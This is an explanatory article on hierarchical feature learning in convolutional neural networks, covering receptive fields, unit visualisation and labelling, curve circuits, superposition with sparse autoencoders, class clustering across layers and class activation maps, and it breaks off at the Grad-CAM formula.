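# Explaining hierarchical feature learning in convolutional neural networks

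## What convolutional networks compute and what there is to explain

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns the pixel values of an image into a list of scores, one for each category, such as cow or Samoyed. It does this through layers of intermediate results, called features, and each layer computes its features from those of the layer below. Engineers choose the number and size of the layers, but training on labelled images sets the weights, which are the values inside the layers. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review for *Nature*, wrote that the key aspect of deep learning is that a general-purpose learning procedure produces the features, rather than human designers.

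A network can label photographs well even when its makers cannot say which features, at which layers, led to the answer "cow". This is a practical problem in science. *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (Spielman and Zwolak, 2026) describes convolutional networks that find solitary waves in images of ultracold atoms far faster than a person could. Such a network may have learned some quirk of the camera or the background that happens to correlate with the waves, and high accuracy alone does not rule that out.

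### From pixels to class scores

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. The first convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small block of weights, say 3 by 3 pixels by 3 colours. The layer places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each of the 27 weights by the value beneath it, and adds up the products and a constant. Then it moves the filter one pixel along and does the same again. The sums from all positions form a new grid, the filter's feature map, also called a channel. In symbols, filter $k$ gives at position $(i,j)$

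$$z_k(i,j) = b_k + \sum_{c}\sum_{u,v} w_{k,c}(u,v)\, x_c(i+u,\, j+v),$$

where $x_c$ is the $c$-th grid of the input, $(u,v)$ runs over the cells of the filter and $b_k$ is the constant.

A 3×3 filter for a grey image might have the weights −1, 0, 1 in each row. The sum of the weights times the pixel values is 0 over a patch of even brightness, because the products cancel. The sum is 3 over a patch that is black (0) except for a white right-hand column (1), and −3 over the mirror image. The filter therefore detects vertical edges where the image goes from dark to bright, left to right.

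The network then applies a non-linearity, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0,z)$, which replaces every negative number with zero. The 3 stays the same and the −3 becomes 0. Without a non-linearity, a single layer could compute anything that twenty layers could, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

The layer applies the same filter at every position, so it needs few weights. A 5 by 5 filter has 25 weights, whereas a detector connected to every pixel of a 100 by 100 grey image has 10,000. According to LeCun and colleagues, this works on photographs because neighbouring pixels tend to vary together and form local patterns, and because a pattern that occurs in one corner of an image can occur anywhere else. People who study trained networks mostly treat a whole channel as a single detector and call it a unit, so "the vertical-edge unit" means the entire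 grid that one filter produces.

Pooling layers then shrink the grids. Max pooling, the usual kind, keeps only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block, which halves the height and width. If an edge shifts by a pixel but stays inside its block, the output doesn't change, so later layers have some tolerance to small movements.

Further convolutional layers repeat the procedure, except that their filters span all the channels below instead of three colours. A 3 by 3 filter above 64 channels has 576 weights, and it can respond to a combination, such as a vertical edge that meets a horizontal one. At the top, the last layer takes the final features $h_1, h_2, \dots$ and computes a weighted sum for each class $c$:

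$$s_c = a_c + \sum_k v_{c,k}\, h_k .$$

This number is the class score, or logit. Finally, the softmax converts the scores into probabilities, $p_c = e^{s_c} / \sum_d e^{s_d}$. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between scores. For a photograph of a Samoyed, a white wolf-like dog, LeCun and colleagues report scores of 16 for Samoyed, 5.7 for papillon, 2.7 for Pomeranian and 0.4 for white wolf.

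### How training sets the weights

Training starts from random weights, so at first the scores are unrelated to the labels. A loss function measures how far the scores are from the labels. The gradient of the loss contains one number per weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly.

Backpropagation computes the gradient. It starts from the derivative of the loss with respect to the scores and applies the chain rule backward through the layers, so one pass gives the derivative for every weight in the network.

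Stochastic gradient descent takes a small batch of images, averages their gradients, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, $w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \partial L/\partial w$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. It then repeats this with another batch. It is called stochastic because estimating the gradient from a few images at a time introduces noise. AlexNet went through 1.2 million images 90 times in batches of 128, or roughly 840,000 steps.

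The usual loss has no term for edges, ears or fur. If a network develops an ear detector, it does so because weight updates in that direction reduced the error on the labels. Backpropagation can also compute, with the weights held fixed, the derivative of one class score with respect to any pixel or internal feature, and many explanation methods start from that derivative.

### How much of the image a unit can respond to

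The receptive field of a position in a feature map is the part of the input image that can influence it. Its width $r$ follows from the sizes of the filters and their strides, the stride being the number of cells a filter moves at each step. Each layer adds its kernel size (the width of its filter or pooling block) minus one, multiplied by the accumulated stride, which is the product of the strides of all layers below it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, write the rule in closed form as

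$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i ,$$

with $k_l$ the kernel size and $s_l$ the stride of layer $l$ (here $s$ is a stride and not a score). For two 3 by 3 convolutions, a 2 by 2 pooling with stride 2 and another 3 by 3 convolution, the arithmetic runs as follows.

| Layer | Kernel size | Stride | Accumulated stride below | Added width | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
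| Convolution | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 × 1 | 3 pixels |
| Convolution | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 × 1 | 5 pixels |
| Pooling | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 × 1 | 6 pixels |
| Convolution | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 × 2 | 10 pixels |

The last convolution adds twice as much width as the earlier ones, though its filter is no larger, because after pooling each step on its grid covers two pixels of the image. For full-sized networks, Araujo and colleagues calculate widths of 195 pixels at the end of AlexNet's convolutional layers, 212 for VGG-16 (2014) and 483 for ResNet-50 (2015). A common input size is 224 pixels a side, so by 2015 a single position in the last feature map could depend on the entire image.

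The size of a unit's receptive field limits what it can detect. A unit with a 5-pixel field cannot detect a dog's head in an ordinary photograph because the head doesn't fit inside, so early features have to be local. Late features don't have to be objects, since a unit with a 483-pixel field may still respond to a small patch of fur. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the influence of pixels falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve and fills only a fraction of the theoretical field. This makes heatmaps drawn from late layers harder to interpret.

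### From the visual cortex to ConvNeXt

The term "receptive field" comes from neuroscience. Starting in 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats and later monkeys. *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative* recounts how they distinguished simple cells, which sum light and dark over fixed regions in a roughly linear way, from complex cells, whose response depends much less on exact position. They proposed that the two kinds form a cascade. Kunihiko Fukushima built that cascade into the neocognitron (1979), using one type of layer to extract local features and another to tolerate shifts. The network learned without labels. During the 1980s several groups trained convolutional networks by backpropagation, and by the late 1990s, according to LeCun and colleagues, one such system read over 10% of all cheques in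 the United States. Mainstream computer vision relied on hand-designed features until 2012, when AlexNet, an eight-layer network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won the ImageNet contest for sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. Its five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the images, an error rate more than ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's.

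In 2026 convolutional networks are used alongside vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to combine information from all of them at every layer. *Pre-training vision models for the classification of alerts from wide-field time-domain surveys* (2025) treats the two as the dominant classes of vision model. Transformers are often said to match or overtake convolutional networks once the training set is large enough; *Enhanced Chest Disease Classification Using an Improved CheXNet Framework with EfficientNetV2-M* (2025) repeats this view without testing it. The best-known counterexample is ConvNeXt, a convolutional network without attention. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) credits its transformer-level performance to design choices borrowed from transformers, including large filters and fewer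 normalisation layers. *MAPS* (2026), which probes 20 vision models of both families, lists the share of ImageNet test images that each labels correctly on its first guess: 56.5% for AlexNet, 69.8% for the small ResNet-18 and 84.1% for ConvNeXt-Base. Much of the classic research on features used AlexNet, VGG and ResNet models, and its findings may not apply to a ConvNeXt.

### Three meanings of "hierarchical"

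Textbooks and papers routinely call the features of these networks hierarchical. The word covers three separate claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

The visual hierarchy is the claim that successive layers respond to edges, then textures or simple motifs, then parts, then whole objects. LeCun and colleagues give the standard version cautiously, saying that the second layer "typically" detects motifs and the third "may" assemble them into parts.

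A class hierarchy orders categories from coarse to fine, such as animal, dog, terrier. ImageNet has one because its categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns this way. A network contains a class hierarchy if, for example, its features separate animals from vehicles at one stage and terriers from spaniels at a later one.

In a compositional hierarchy, each feature is a function of a few simpler features below it. LeCun and colleagues claim that natural images have this structure, in which edges form motifs, motifs form parts, and parts form objects. Whether a network trained on these images learns the same structure is a separate question.

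A network could easily have one of these kinds of hierarchy without the others. For example, it might recognise leopards by combining edges into spots and spots into patches of spotted fur, then compute the class score directly from those patches. Each step combines a few simpler features, so the network is compositional, but its visual hierarchy stops at texture because no unit responds to a paw, a head or a whole leopard. A network with a single hidden layer might sort animals from vehicles by colour and then breeds of dog by shade of coat. Its outputs would follow a class hierarchy, but it would have no succession of visual features. A network trained on ten unrelated categories might progress from edges to parts to objects without having any coarse and fine classes to arrange. The visual progression could also exist without the compositional one, for example if a unit for dogs' heads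 depended a little on each of 500 channels below it, with no small group accounting for its response.

### When a feature counts for a class

A unit can fire on every image of a class and still contribute nothing to the network's choice of that class over another. Suppose a unit near the top of a network detects grass and fires on every photograph of a cow in the collection. If its weights into the cow score and the sheep score are both 0.5, then a value of 4 raises both scores by 2. The ratio of the two probabilities depends only on the difference between the scores, so it does not change.

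A class-discriminative feature is one whose presence raises the score of one class relative to the others, so whether a feature is discriminative depends on which classes are compared. Suppose a unit that detects grass adds 2 to the cow and sheep scores and nothing to the car score. After a softmax, the unit multiplies the odds of cow against car by $e^2$, about 7.4, but leaves the odds of cow against sheep unchanged.

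Several weaker properties are easier to measure and are often used in place of this one. A unit is active on an image if its output there is large, and the grass detector is active on every cow photograph. A unit is selective for a class if it responds more strongly to images of that class than to others. Selectivity depends on which inputs the unit responds to, not on where its output goes. A unit could respond only to cow faces and still be irrelevant to the decision because its weights into every class score are near zero. A property is decodable from a layer if a separate classifier, trained on that layer's features, can predict it. For example, the time of day may well be decodable from overall brightness in a network whose class scores do not depend on it.

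A unit below the last layer affects a class score through every later layer, and its effect changes from image to image, so researchers have to calculate or measure it rather than read it from a single weight. They usually express the result as an attribution, which assigns shares of the score to pixels, positions, channels or layers. For pixels, *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022) defines an attribution as one number per input value for a given output. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels therefore has over 150,000 of these numbers, usually drawn as a heatmap over the image.

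If the score were a plain weighted sum of the inputs, each input's share would be its weight times its value. Real networks combine inputs in ways that have no obvious split. For example, a score might be 1 when an ear and a muzzle are both visible and 0 otherwise. Hiding either one then lowers the score by 1, so the two losses add up to twice the score. If instead either one is enough, hiding only one changes nothing, but hiding both lowers the score to 0. Every attribution method has some convention for such cases, so two methods can assign different shares for the same network without either being wrong.

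Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes, whether or not it looks right to a person. If a network recognises cows by the pasture, a faithful heatmap highlights the grass, even though one highlighting the cow would look more convincing. Spielman and Zwolak distrust the common heatmap methods for this kind of reason, calling them "heuristic visualizations". For their atom images, they prefer a simpler model whose predictions break down exactly into contributions from named physical features. That model did better than the convolutional network in their comparison, but it uses a handful of measurements that physicists had already chosen, and nobody has such a list for ordinary photographs.

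### What each kind of evidence can answer

Researchers can observe a trained network, for instance by collecting the images on which a unit responds most. This can show that the grass detector responds to grass, but not that its response affects the network's output. Observations are harder to interpret when a network represents more features than it has units, so that one unit takes part in several (superposition). Backward calculation starts from the cow score and estimates how much of it came through the grass unit on a particular photograph. Researchers can test this estimate by intervention, in which they set the unit to zero or cover the grass in the image and record whether the score for "cow" falls relative to "sheep".

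Controlled experiments test what the network relies on in general. Photographs of cows on beaches, for example, separate the animal from the pasture, which ordinary photographs seldom do. Researchers can also observe training to find when the grass detector appeared, and whether that was before or after the units for legs and horns. Mathematical theory aims to explain why gradient descent would find one of these before the other, and how many labelled photographs it needs to find either. The proofs concern simplified networks and artificial data, so experiments are needed to test how far they hold for a network trained on real photographs of cows.

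## Observing trained networks: what units and layers respond to

The simplest way to find out what a unit detects is to run thousands of images through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. This is unnecessary for the first layer, where filters multiply pixel values and can be viewed directly as small colour pictures. In networks trained on photographs, many of these pictures show edges at various angles. Filters in higher layers multiply other feature maps, so they can't be viewed this way, and the images that activate their units most are often ambiguous. For example, if the nine photographs that activate a unit most all show dogs on lawns, the unit could be detecting dogs, fur or grass.

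### Projecting an activation back to pixels

Zeiler and Fergus (2014), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, dealt with this ambiguity by running the network in reverse. Their deconvolutional network starts from one strong activation in one feature map, sets every other activation in that layer to zero, and passes the result down towards the image. At each layer it performs up to three operations:

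1. Unpooling undoes max pooling. On the way up, the procedure records which cell of each block held the largest value. On the way down, it puts the value back in that cell and fills the others with zeros.
2. Rectification applies the ReLU again.
3. Filtering applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, so that each value spreads over the patch below it in proportion to the weights.

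The result faintly shows which structures in that photograph caused the activation. It always resembles a piece of the photograph because the recorded pooling positions come from there. The calculation is close to differentiating the activation with respect to the pixels, and differs mainly in how it treats the ReLU.

Zeiler and Fergus trained an eight-layer network modelled on AlexNet. For a random subset of feature maps, they showed the projections of the nine strongest activations on ImageNet's validation images. For layer 1, they showed the filters themselves. Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, and layer 3 to textures such as mesh, and to printed text. Some maps in layer 4 responded to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and some in layer 5 to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in varied poses. One map in layer 5 responded to nine patches that looked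 as if they had little in common, but the projections showed that the common element was grass in the background.

The pictures also showed that AlexNet's first layer had few filters for medium-sized detail and that its second layer contained artefacts caused by the first layer's large stride. Zeiler and Fergus therefore shrank the first layer's filters from 11 to 7 pixels and halved its stride from 4 to 2. Their network's top five predictions missed the correct label on 16.5% of validation images, compared with 18.2% for AlexNet.

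This evidence for the visual hierarchy is weaker than its fame suggests. The authors interpreted a sample of maps by eye and did not count how many maps in layer 4 showed recognisable parts and how many showed nothing they could name. The method also handles one activation at a time, so it misses anything a layer represents through several units together.

### Optimising an image for a unit

Feature visualisation needs no photograph. It searches for an image $x$ that makes unit $k$ respond as strongly as possible:

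$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[\, a_k(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big],$$

where $a_k(x)$ is the unit's activation, $R$ is a penalty on unnatural images, such as ones full of pixel noise, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The search starts from random noise. Backpropagation gives the derivative of the activation with respect to each pixel, and the procedure changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation. After many repetitions a pattern emerges.

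Optimising images to excite a unit can separate what the unit responds to from what merely accompanies it. Many of the photographs that most excite one unit in InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014, show clocks. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) optimised images for this unit and got curves every time, even when the optimisation also favoured varied images. The clocks had excited the unit because they have round rims.

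But an optimised image need not reflect what a unit does on photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, proved the point by construction. They took a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to doughnuts, and trained a small classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the synthetic images that occur during visualisation. Then they wired up a new unit $A$:

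$$B = \max(0,\, D - kE), \quad C = \max(0,\, F - k(1-E)), \quad A = B + C,$$

with $k$ a large constant. On a photograph, $E$ is 1, so $B$ falls to zero and $A$ equals the feather unit. During visualisation $E$ is 0, and $A$ equals the doughnut unit. With this circuit on every unit of InceptionV1's last layer they could shuffle all the visualisations, or turn them into the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on ImageNet only went from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second trick, which needs no classifier, gave all 512 units of a layer in ResNet-50 nearly the same visualisation and left accuracy unchanged.

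Geirhos and colleagues concede that such tampering may rarely be plausible. Their more important test used ordinary networks. Two photographs of cats should activate many of the same units, such as those for paws, and a good visualisation of the "cat" unit should activate them too. They compared activations layer by layer and found that the network mostly processes visualisations along different paths from photographs of the same class. They also proved that visualisation can be reliable only for a very small set of functions, so it can't be relied on for a network about which nothing else is known.

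A visualisation shows one input that would activate a unit strongly, usually more strongly than any photograph does. It provides a useful hypothesis about what the unit responds to, which then has to be confirmed with photographs.

### Labelling units by overlap

Both methods produce pictures that a person must interpret. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the person with a score. They assembled a collection of images in which people or programs had labelled 1,197 visual concepts, many of them pixel by pixel, in six groups: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions, enlarged the feature map to the size of the image, and marked the region above the threshold. The score for unit $k$ and concept $c$ is the overlap of that region $M_k$ with the labelled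 region $L_c$, summed over the images:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|} .$$

A unit counts as a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score exceeds 0.04.

This cut-off is lenient. If the unit marks 100 pixels and the concept covers 100, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough, since 8/192 is 0.042. Scores for common concepts are also limited, since a unit that marks only 0.5% of all positions cannot score above 0.1 for a concept that covers 5% of them. In this literature, "dog detector" means that "dog" is the best available label for the unit, even though the unit may miss most dogs.

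In AlexNet, colours and textures dominated the labels in the first two convolutional layers, and more object and part detectors appeared in the fifth. Part of this trend may come from the label vocabulary, which has no category for edges or curves. Among units that people could interpret, human raters accepted 71% of the labels in the fifth layer but only 37% in the first.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied the method to a VGG-16 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. This time they used the top 1% of activations and 1,825 concepts, and did not count textures. The table shows how many different concepts the units in two late layers matched.

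| Layer of VGG-16 | Object classes | Parts | Materials | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5_1 (third from last) | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| conv5_3 (last) | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 |

The number of object classes nearly doubles over two layers, while the number of parts peaks earlier and then declines a little. This loosely fits the visual hierarchy, since parts, materials and colours remain in the last layer. The network was trained only on scene labels, yet unit 150 of the last layer responded to aeroplanes. A threshold on that unit's activation separated ImageNet's two aeroplane classes from the other classes with 85.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

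One experiment in the 2017 study bears on whether single units are the right thing to examine. A layer's activations at one position form a list of numbers, one per channel, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated this space for the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer. Rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it, but the rotated axes matched 80% fewer concepts than the original ones. They would have matched as many if all directions were equally meaningful, so training had placed at least some concepts on individual units.

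Bau and colleagues also reported that deeper networks had more detectors, with ResNet ahead of VGG, GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) and AlexNet. But in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) ran psychophysical experiments on how well people understand individual units, and found no improvement from a bigger model, a bigger dataset, a different architecture or a different training scheme. The two findings are compatible, since a layer can detect more distinct concepts simply by having more units. When Bau and colleagues tripled the width of AlexNet's fifth layer, the number of detectors rose but accuracy did not.

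### Reading a feature from the weights

A label doesn't explain how a unit comes to respond as it does, so researchers have to look at the connections. In 2020 a group at OpenAI began publishing such work on InceptionV1 in the online journal Distill, including a catalogue of every unit in the first five layers. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out the programme in *Zoom In*. They call a set of features and the weights between them a circuit, and argue that people can read the network's algorithm from those weights.

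Their best-documented case is a family of ten units in a layer called mixed3b, or 3b. Each responds to curves of one orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. Cammarata and colleagues examined the unit that responds to clocks most closely. One of the researchers sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, and the images with strong activations were mostly curves of the right orientation. Curves that the researchers drew raised the unit's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. When they rotated a photograph, one unit in the family stopped responding as the next began to respond.

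The evidence is less clear for weak responses. Images labelled as clear or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's expected activation. The rest came from images that the labeller had put in other groups, though he had missed faint curves in some of them. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could also shift the response by several standard deviations.

The layer below, 3a, contains simpler curve detectors. A 5 by 5 block of weights connects each of these to each curve unit in 3b (strictly, the block is the product of two sets of weights and ignores a ReLU between them). Where the two units respond most strongly to the same orientation, the positive weights lie along an arc, with small negative or zero weights around it. The 3b unit therefore adds up the evidence for a short piece of curve at each point along a longer one. For example, with invented numbers, if the arc covers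 five cells with a weight of 0.2 each and the 3a unit has an activation of 10 in all five, it contributes 10 to the sum in 3b. Where the two units respond most strongly to opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve that bends the opposite way lowers the sum.

The same sequence extends to earlier and later layers. Two layers below 3b, some units respond to small concentric curves and others to lines with short perpendicular strokes. The 3a units still respond weakly to curves rotated by 180 degrees, but the 3b units do not. In the layer above 3b, one unit looks like another curve detector but responds to the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle.

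In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) checked their understanding of the mechanism by building curve detectors with weights they set by hand. These detectors responded approximately as the learned ones do across a range of radii and orientations. Because this test doesn't rely on interpreting pictures, the curve circuit is some of the best evidence that a trained network contains a compositional hierarchy, at least in its early layers. Even in this circuit, Olah and colleagues note many smaller connections whose role they do not understand.

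They also describe circuits in later layers. One detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads in separate pathways that inhibit each other, then combines them in units that respond to both. Another detects cars from windows at the top of the filter and wheels at the bottom. They also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet, but call their evidence that circuits recur across networks anecdotal.

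### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

In the layer after the car circuit, InceptionV1 spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs, and no unit detects only cars. Another unit responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues call such units polysemantic and attribute them to superposition, in which features share units.

A toy case shows how sharing can work. Let unit $A$ have the value 1 for dogs and for cars, and unit $B$ the value 1 for boats and for cars. The next layer can still recover all three features from the two units:

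$$\text{dog} = \max(0, A-B), \quad \text{boat} = \max(0, B-A), \quad \text{car} = \max(0, A+B-1).$$

This works as long as dogs and boats do not occur together. A dog on a boat sets both units to 1, so the next layer computes "car". Superposition uses fewer units but causes errors on rare combinations. A large layer has far more room for features, because a space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular.

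If features lie along directions that mix several units, labels for single units will miss them. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It is a small second network, trained on the activations of the first. For the list $x$ of channel values at one position, its basic form computes

$$f_i = \max(0,\, w_i \cdot x + c_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i,$$

and training minimises

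$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction in the layer's space, and $f_i$ measures how strongly that feature is present. The first term of the objective rewards an accurate reconstruction of $x$. The second penalises every active feature, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each activation from only a few of the many available features. Researchers hope that these few correspond to things a person can name.

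The curve detectors were a good test because the ten units in 3b leave gaps between the orientations they cover. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained autoencoders with up to eight times as many features as the layer had channels, each on about five billion activations. The autoencoders recovered features that match the known curve units and others that fill several of the gaps. Tests with drawn curves confirmed the features' preferred orientations.

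Gorton also looked at a unit in 3b that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into two single-curve features and one feature that still responded to both curves. When she raised $\lambda$, the two-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features grew. This supports her earlier suspicion that the two-curve feature was a failure of the autoencoder. It also means that the features depend partly on $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses. Gorton presents her results as examples and does not claim to have tested systematically how often autoencoders improve on units.

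The design of InceptionV1 complicates this work because its later layers consist of parallel branches with filters of different sizes. Gorton first trained autoencoders on one branch at a time, assuming that each feature would be in the branch whose filters suit it best. When she then trained on all of 3b at once, even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the 5 by 5 branch, and many features were spread across branches, so an autoencoder trained on one branch will miss part of them.

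*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) analyses whole layers from the start and covers the five layers after 3b, mixed4a to mixed4e. Its autoencoders keep only the 32 largest features at each position instead of using a sparsity penalty. In most of these layers, the features concentrated in the 5 by 5 branch respond to animals, in particular poses and positions in the earlier layers and of particular species in the later ones. Colour features in mixed4d sit largely in a branch with 1 by 1 filters. The concentration is only partial, as the 5 by 5 branch in mixed4d carries roughly 40% to 60% of each animal-part feature.

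In Bozoukov's example of a circuit, features for animals facing left or right in mixed4b lead to one for animals' faces in mixed4c, and then to features for fluffy white dogs and for dogs' legs in mixed4d. This differs from the textbook order, in which parts come before wholes. He shows selected examples and gives no full count, so it is unclear how typical this is.

### How classes separate with depth

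Researchers can also study a layer without naming its features, by treating each image as a point in the layer's activation space and checking which images lie close together. Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) did this in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* for 90,000 ImageNet photographs from 300 classes, mainly using ResNet-152. They estimated the density of points around each image and counted the density peaks, each of which marks a cluster of similar images.

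| Layer of ResNet-152 | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Input | two large ones, roughly light and dark images |
| 34 | one |
| 97 | two large ones, mostly animals and mostly artefacts |
| 142 | the same two, holding 97% of images |
| 145 to 148 | many, including groups such as insects, dogs and four-wheeled vehicles |
| 152 onward | about one per class |

The early layers remove the difference between light and dark images, which is useless for classification. By layer 34, the images cluster around a few very plain ones, such as a dot on a uniform background, and one image is among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 others. The class hierarchy then appears from coarse to fine, mostly in late layers. On average, 10% of an image's nearest neighbours belong to its own class at layer 142, and 72% do at layer 152. Doimo and colleagues compare this rapid change to nucleation, the sudden formation of droplets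 or crystals. Clusters in the output layer still reflect the coarse groups, so similar dog breeds lie close together and mammals lie apart from other animals.

The early split is rougher than the table suggests. The clusters at layer 142 score 0.22 for agreement with the division into animals and artefacts, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means a perfect match. How sudden the transition appears also depends on the measure. Linear CKA, a common index of similarity between layers, rises steadily from the early layers because it reflects broad structure that nearest neighbours do not. The same team found no sharp transition in networks trained on simpler datasets with ten classes.

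In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, a thesis finished in 2022, Doimo (2025) extended the analysis to a vision transformer. The transformer's clusters also formed from coarse to fine, but more gradually, and were already present in the middle of the network.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a class hierarchy in individual autoencoder features of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, not a convolutional network. For each feature, they listed the ImageNet classes that activate it, found the narrowest WordNet category containing them all, and calculated what share of that category's classes the feature covers. A feature that responded to seven kinds of bird covered 12% of its category. At layer 24, most features responded either to a single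 class or to many unrelated ones. By layer 36, 90 features each covered every class in a broader category, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments. The broad categories become clearer with depth in DINOv2, whereas in ResNet-152 the broad split came first and then broke up. The two studies used different measures as well as different architectures, so neither result can substitute for the other.

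In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) group the activations at each of several layers into a handful of clusters. They summarise an image's route through the network as the sequence of clusters it falls into, for example 2→1→2→4. In one test, they trained a small convolutional network to tell cats from dogs after adding a red patch to most cat pictures and a blue patch to most dog pictures. The main paths split almost perfectly by patch colour. One path contained 4,578 images, of which 4,576 had a blue patch.

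Kroeger and Bindschaedler measure faithfulness by training a random forest to predict the network's output from the path alone. For a convolutional network that sorts portraits into five hair types, including bald, the forest matched the network on 71% of images when given only the final layer's five clusters and on 81% when given the full path. The full path excludes the early convolutional blocks. They conclude that the intermediate layers add a significant amount of context about the model's decisions.

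A simpler explanation for much of the gain is that clusters from earlier layers restore some of the detail lost when the final layer's activations were grouped into five clusters. The exact activations determine the output, so a forest that is right only 71% of the time must be missing some of that detail. Finer clusters in the final layer can also restore some of it, and with 15 clusters instead of five, the full path reached about 90%. The rise from 71% to 81% shows that the earlier layers contain information about the answer, but not which of that information the network uses.

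### Response and use

Unit 150 of VGG-16 responds to aeroplanes, but this does not show that it helps the network recognise a scene as an airfield. Its overlap score, the images that activate it most strongly and its accuracy on ImageNet are all measures of selectivity, which does not depend on where the unit's output goes.

Circuits narrow the gap, because the weights from 3a to 3b show how one layer uses another's output. But many more layers lie between a curve detector in 3b and the score for "teapot", and each can change the detector's contribution. Bau and colleagues switched units off to test whether a unit that activates on trees has a causal role in recognising the scene or merely correlates with it.

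## Attribution by backward calculation: heatmaps at one layer and across layers

Unit 150 of VGG-16 responds to aeroplanes, and a backward calculation can estimate how much it contributed to the "airfield" score for a given photograph. A single backward pass gives the derivative of the score with respect to every channel. *Deeply Explain CNN via Hierarchical Decomposition* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports that estimating the channels' contributions this way on VGG-16 took about 50 milliseconds per image, compared with about 10 seconds for switching channels off one at a time.

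### A heatmap from the last layer

In many networks the last feature maps reach the class scores by a short route. ResNet-50 averages each of its final feature maps over the $N$ positions and takes a weighted sum of the averages. If $A_k(i,j)$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$ and $v_{c,k}$ is the weight from channel $k$ to class $c$, the class score is

$$s_c = a_c + \sum_k v_{c,k}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j) = a_c + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\Big[\sum_k v_{c,k}\,A_k(i,j)\Big].$$

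The second form only changes the order of the sums, but the bracket now holds one number per position. These numbers make up the class activation map (CAM), which Bolei Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2016:

$$M_c(i,j) = \sum_k v_{c,k}\,A_k(i,j).$$

Suppose that in the cow score, a grass channel has weight 0.5 and a cow-face channel has weight 1. The two channels have activations 4 and 0 at a patch of pasture, and 0 and 3 at the cow's head, so the map is 2 at the pasture and 3 at the head. The class score equals the map's average plus the constant $a_c$, so CAM divides the score among positions without approximation.

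The division is exact only for positions in the last feature map. That map usually has 7 by 7 cells. Software enlarges it to the image's 224 by 224 pixels, but each cell can depend on pixels far outside the square it covers in the enlarged map.

CAM also requires that averaging and a single weighted sum follow the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM, published by Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues in 2017, removes this requirement by computing the channel weights from the gradient:

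$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A_k(i,j)}, \qquad L_c(i,j) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c\,A_k(i,j)\Big).$$

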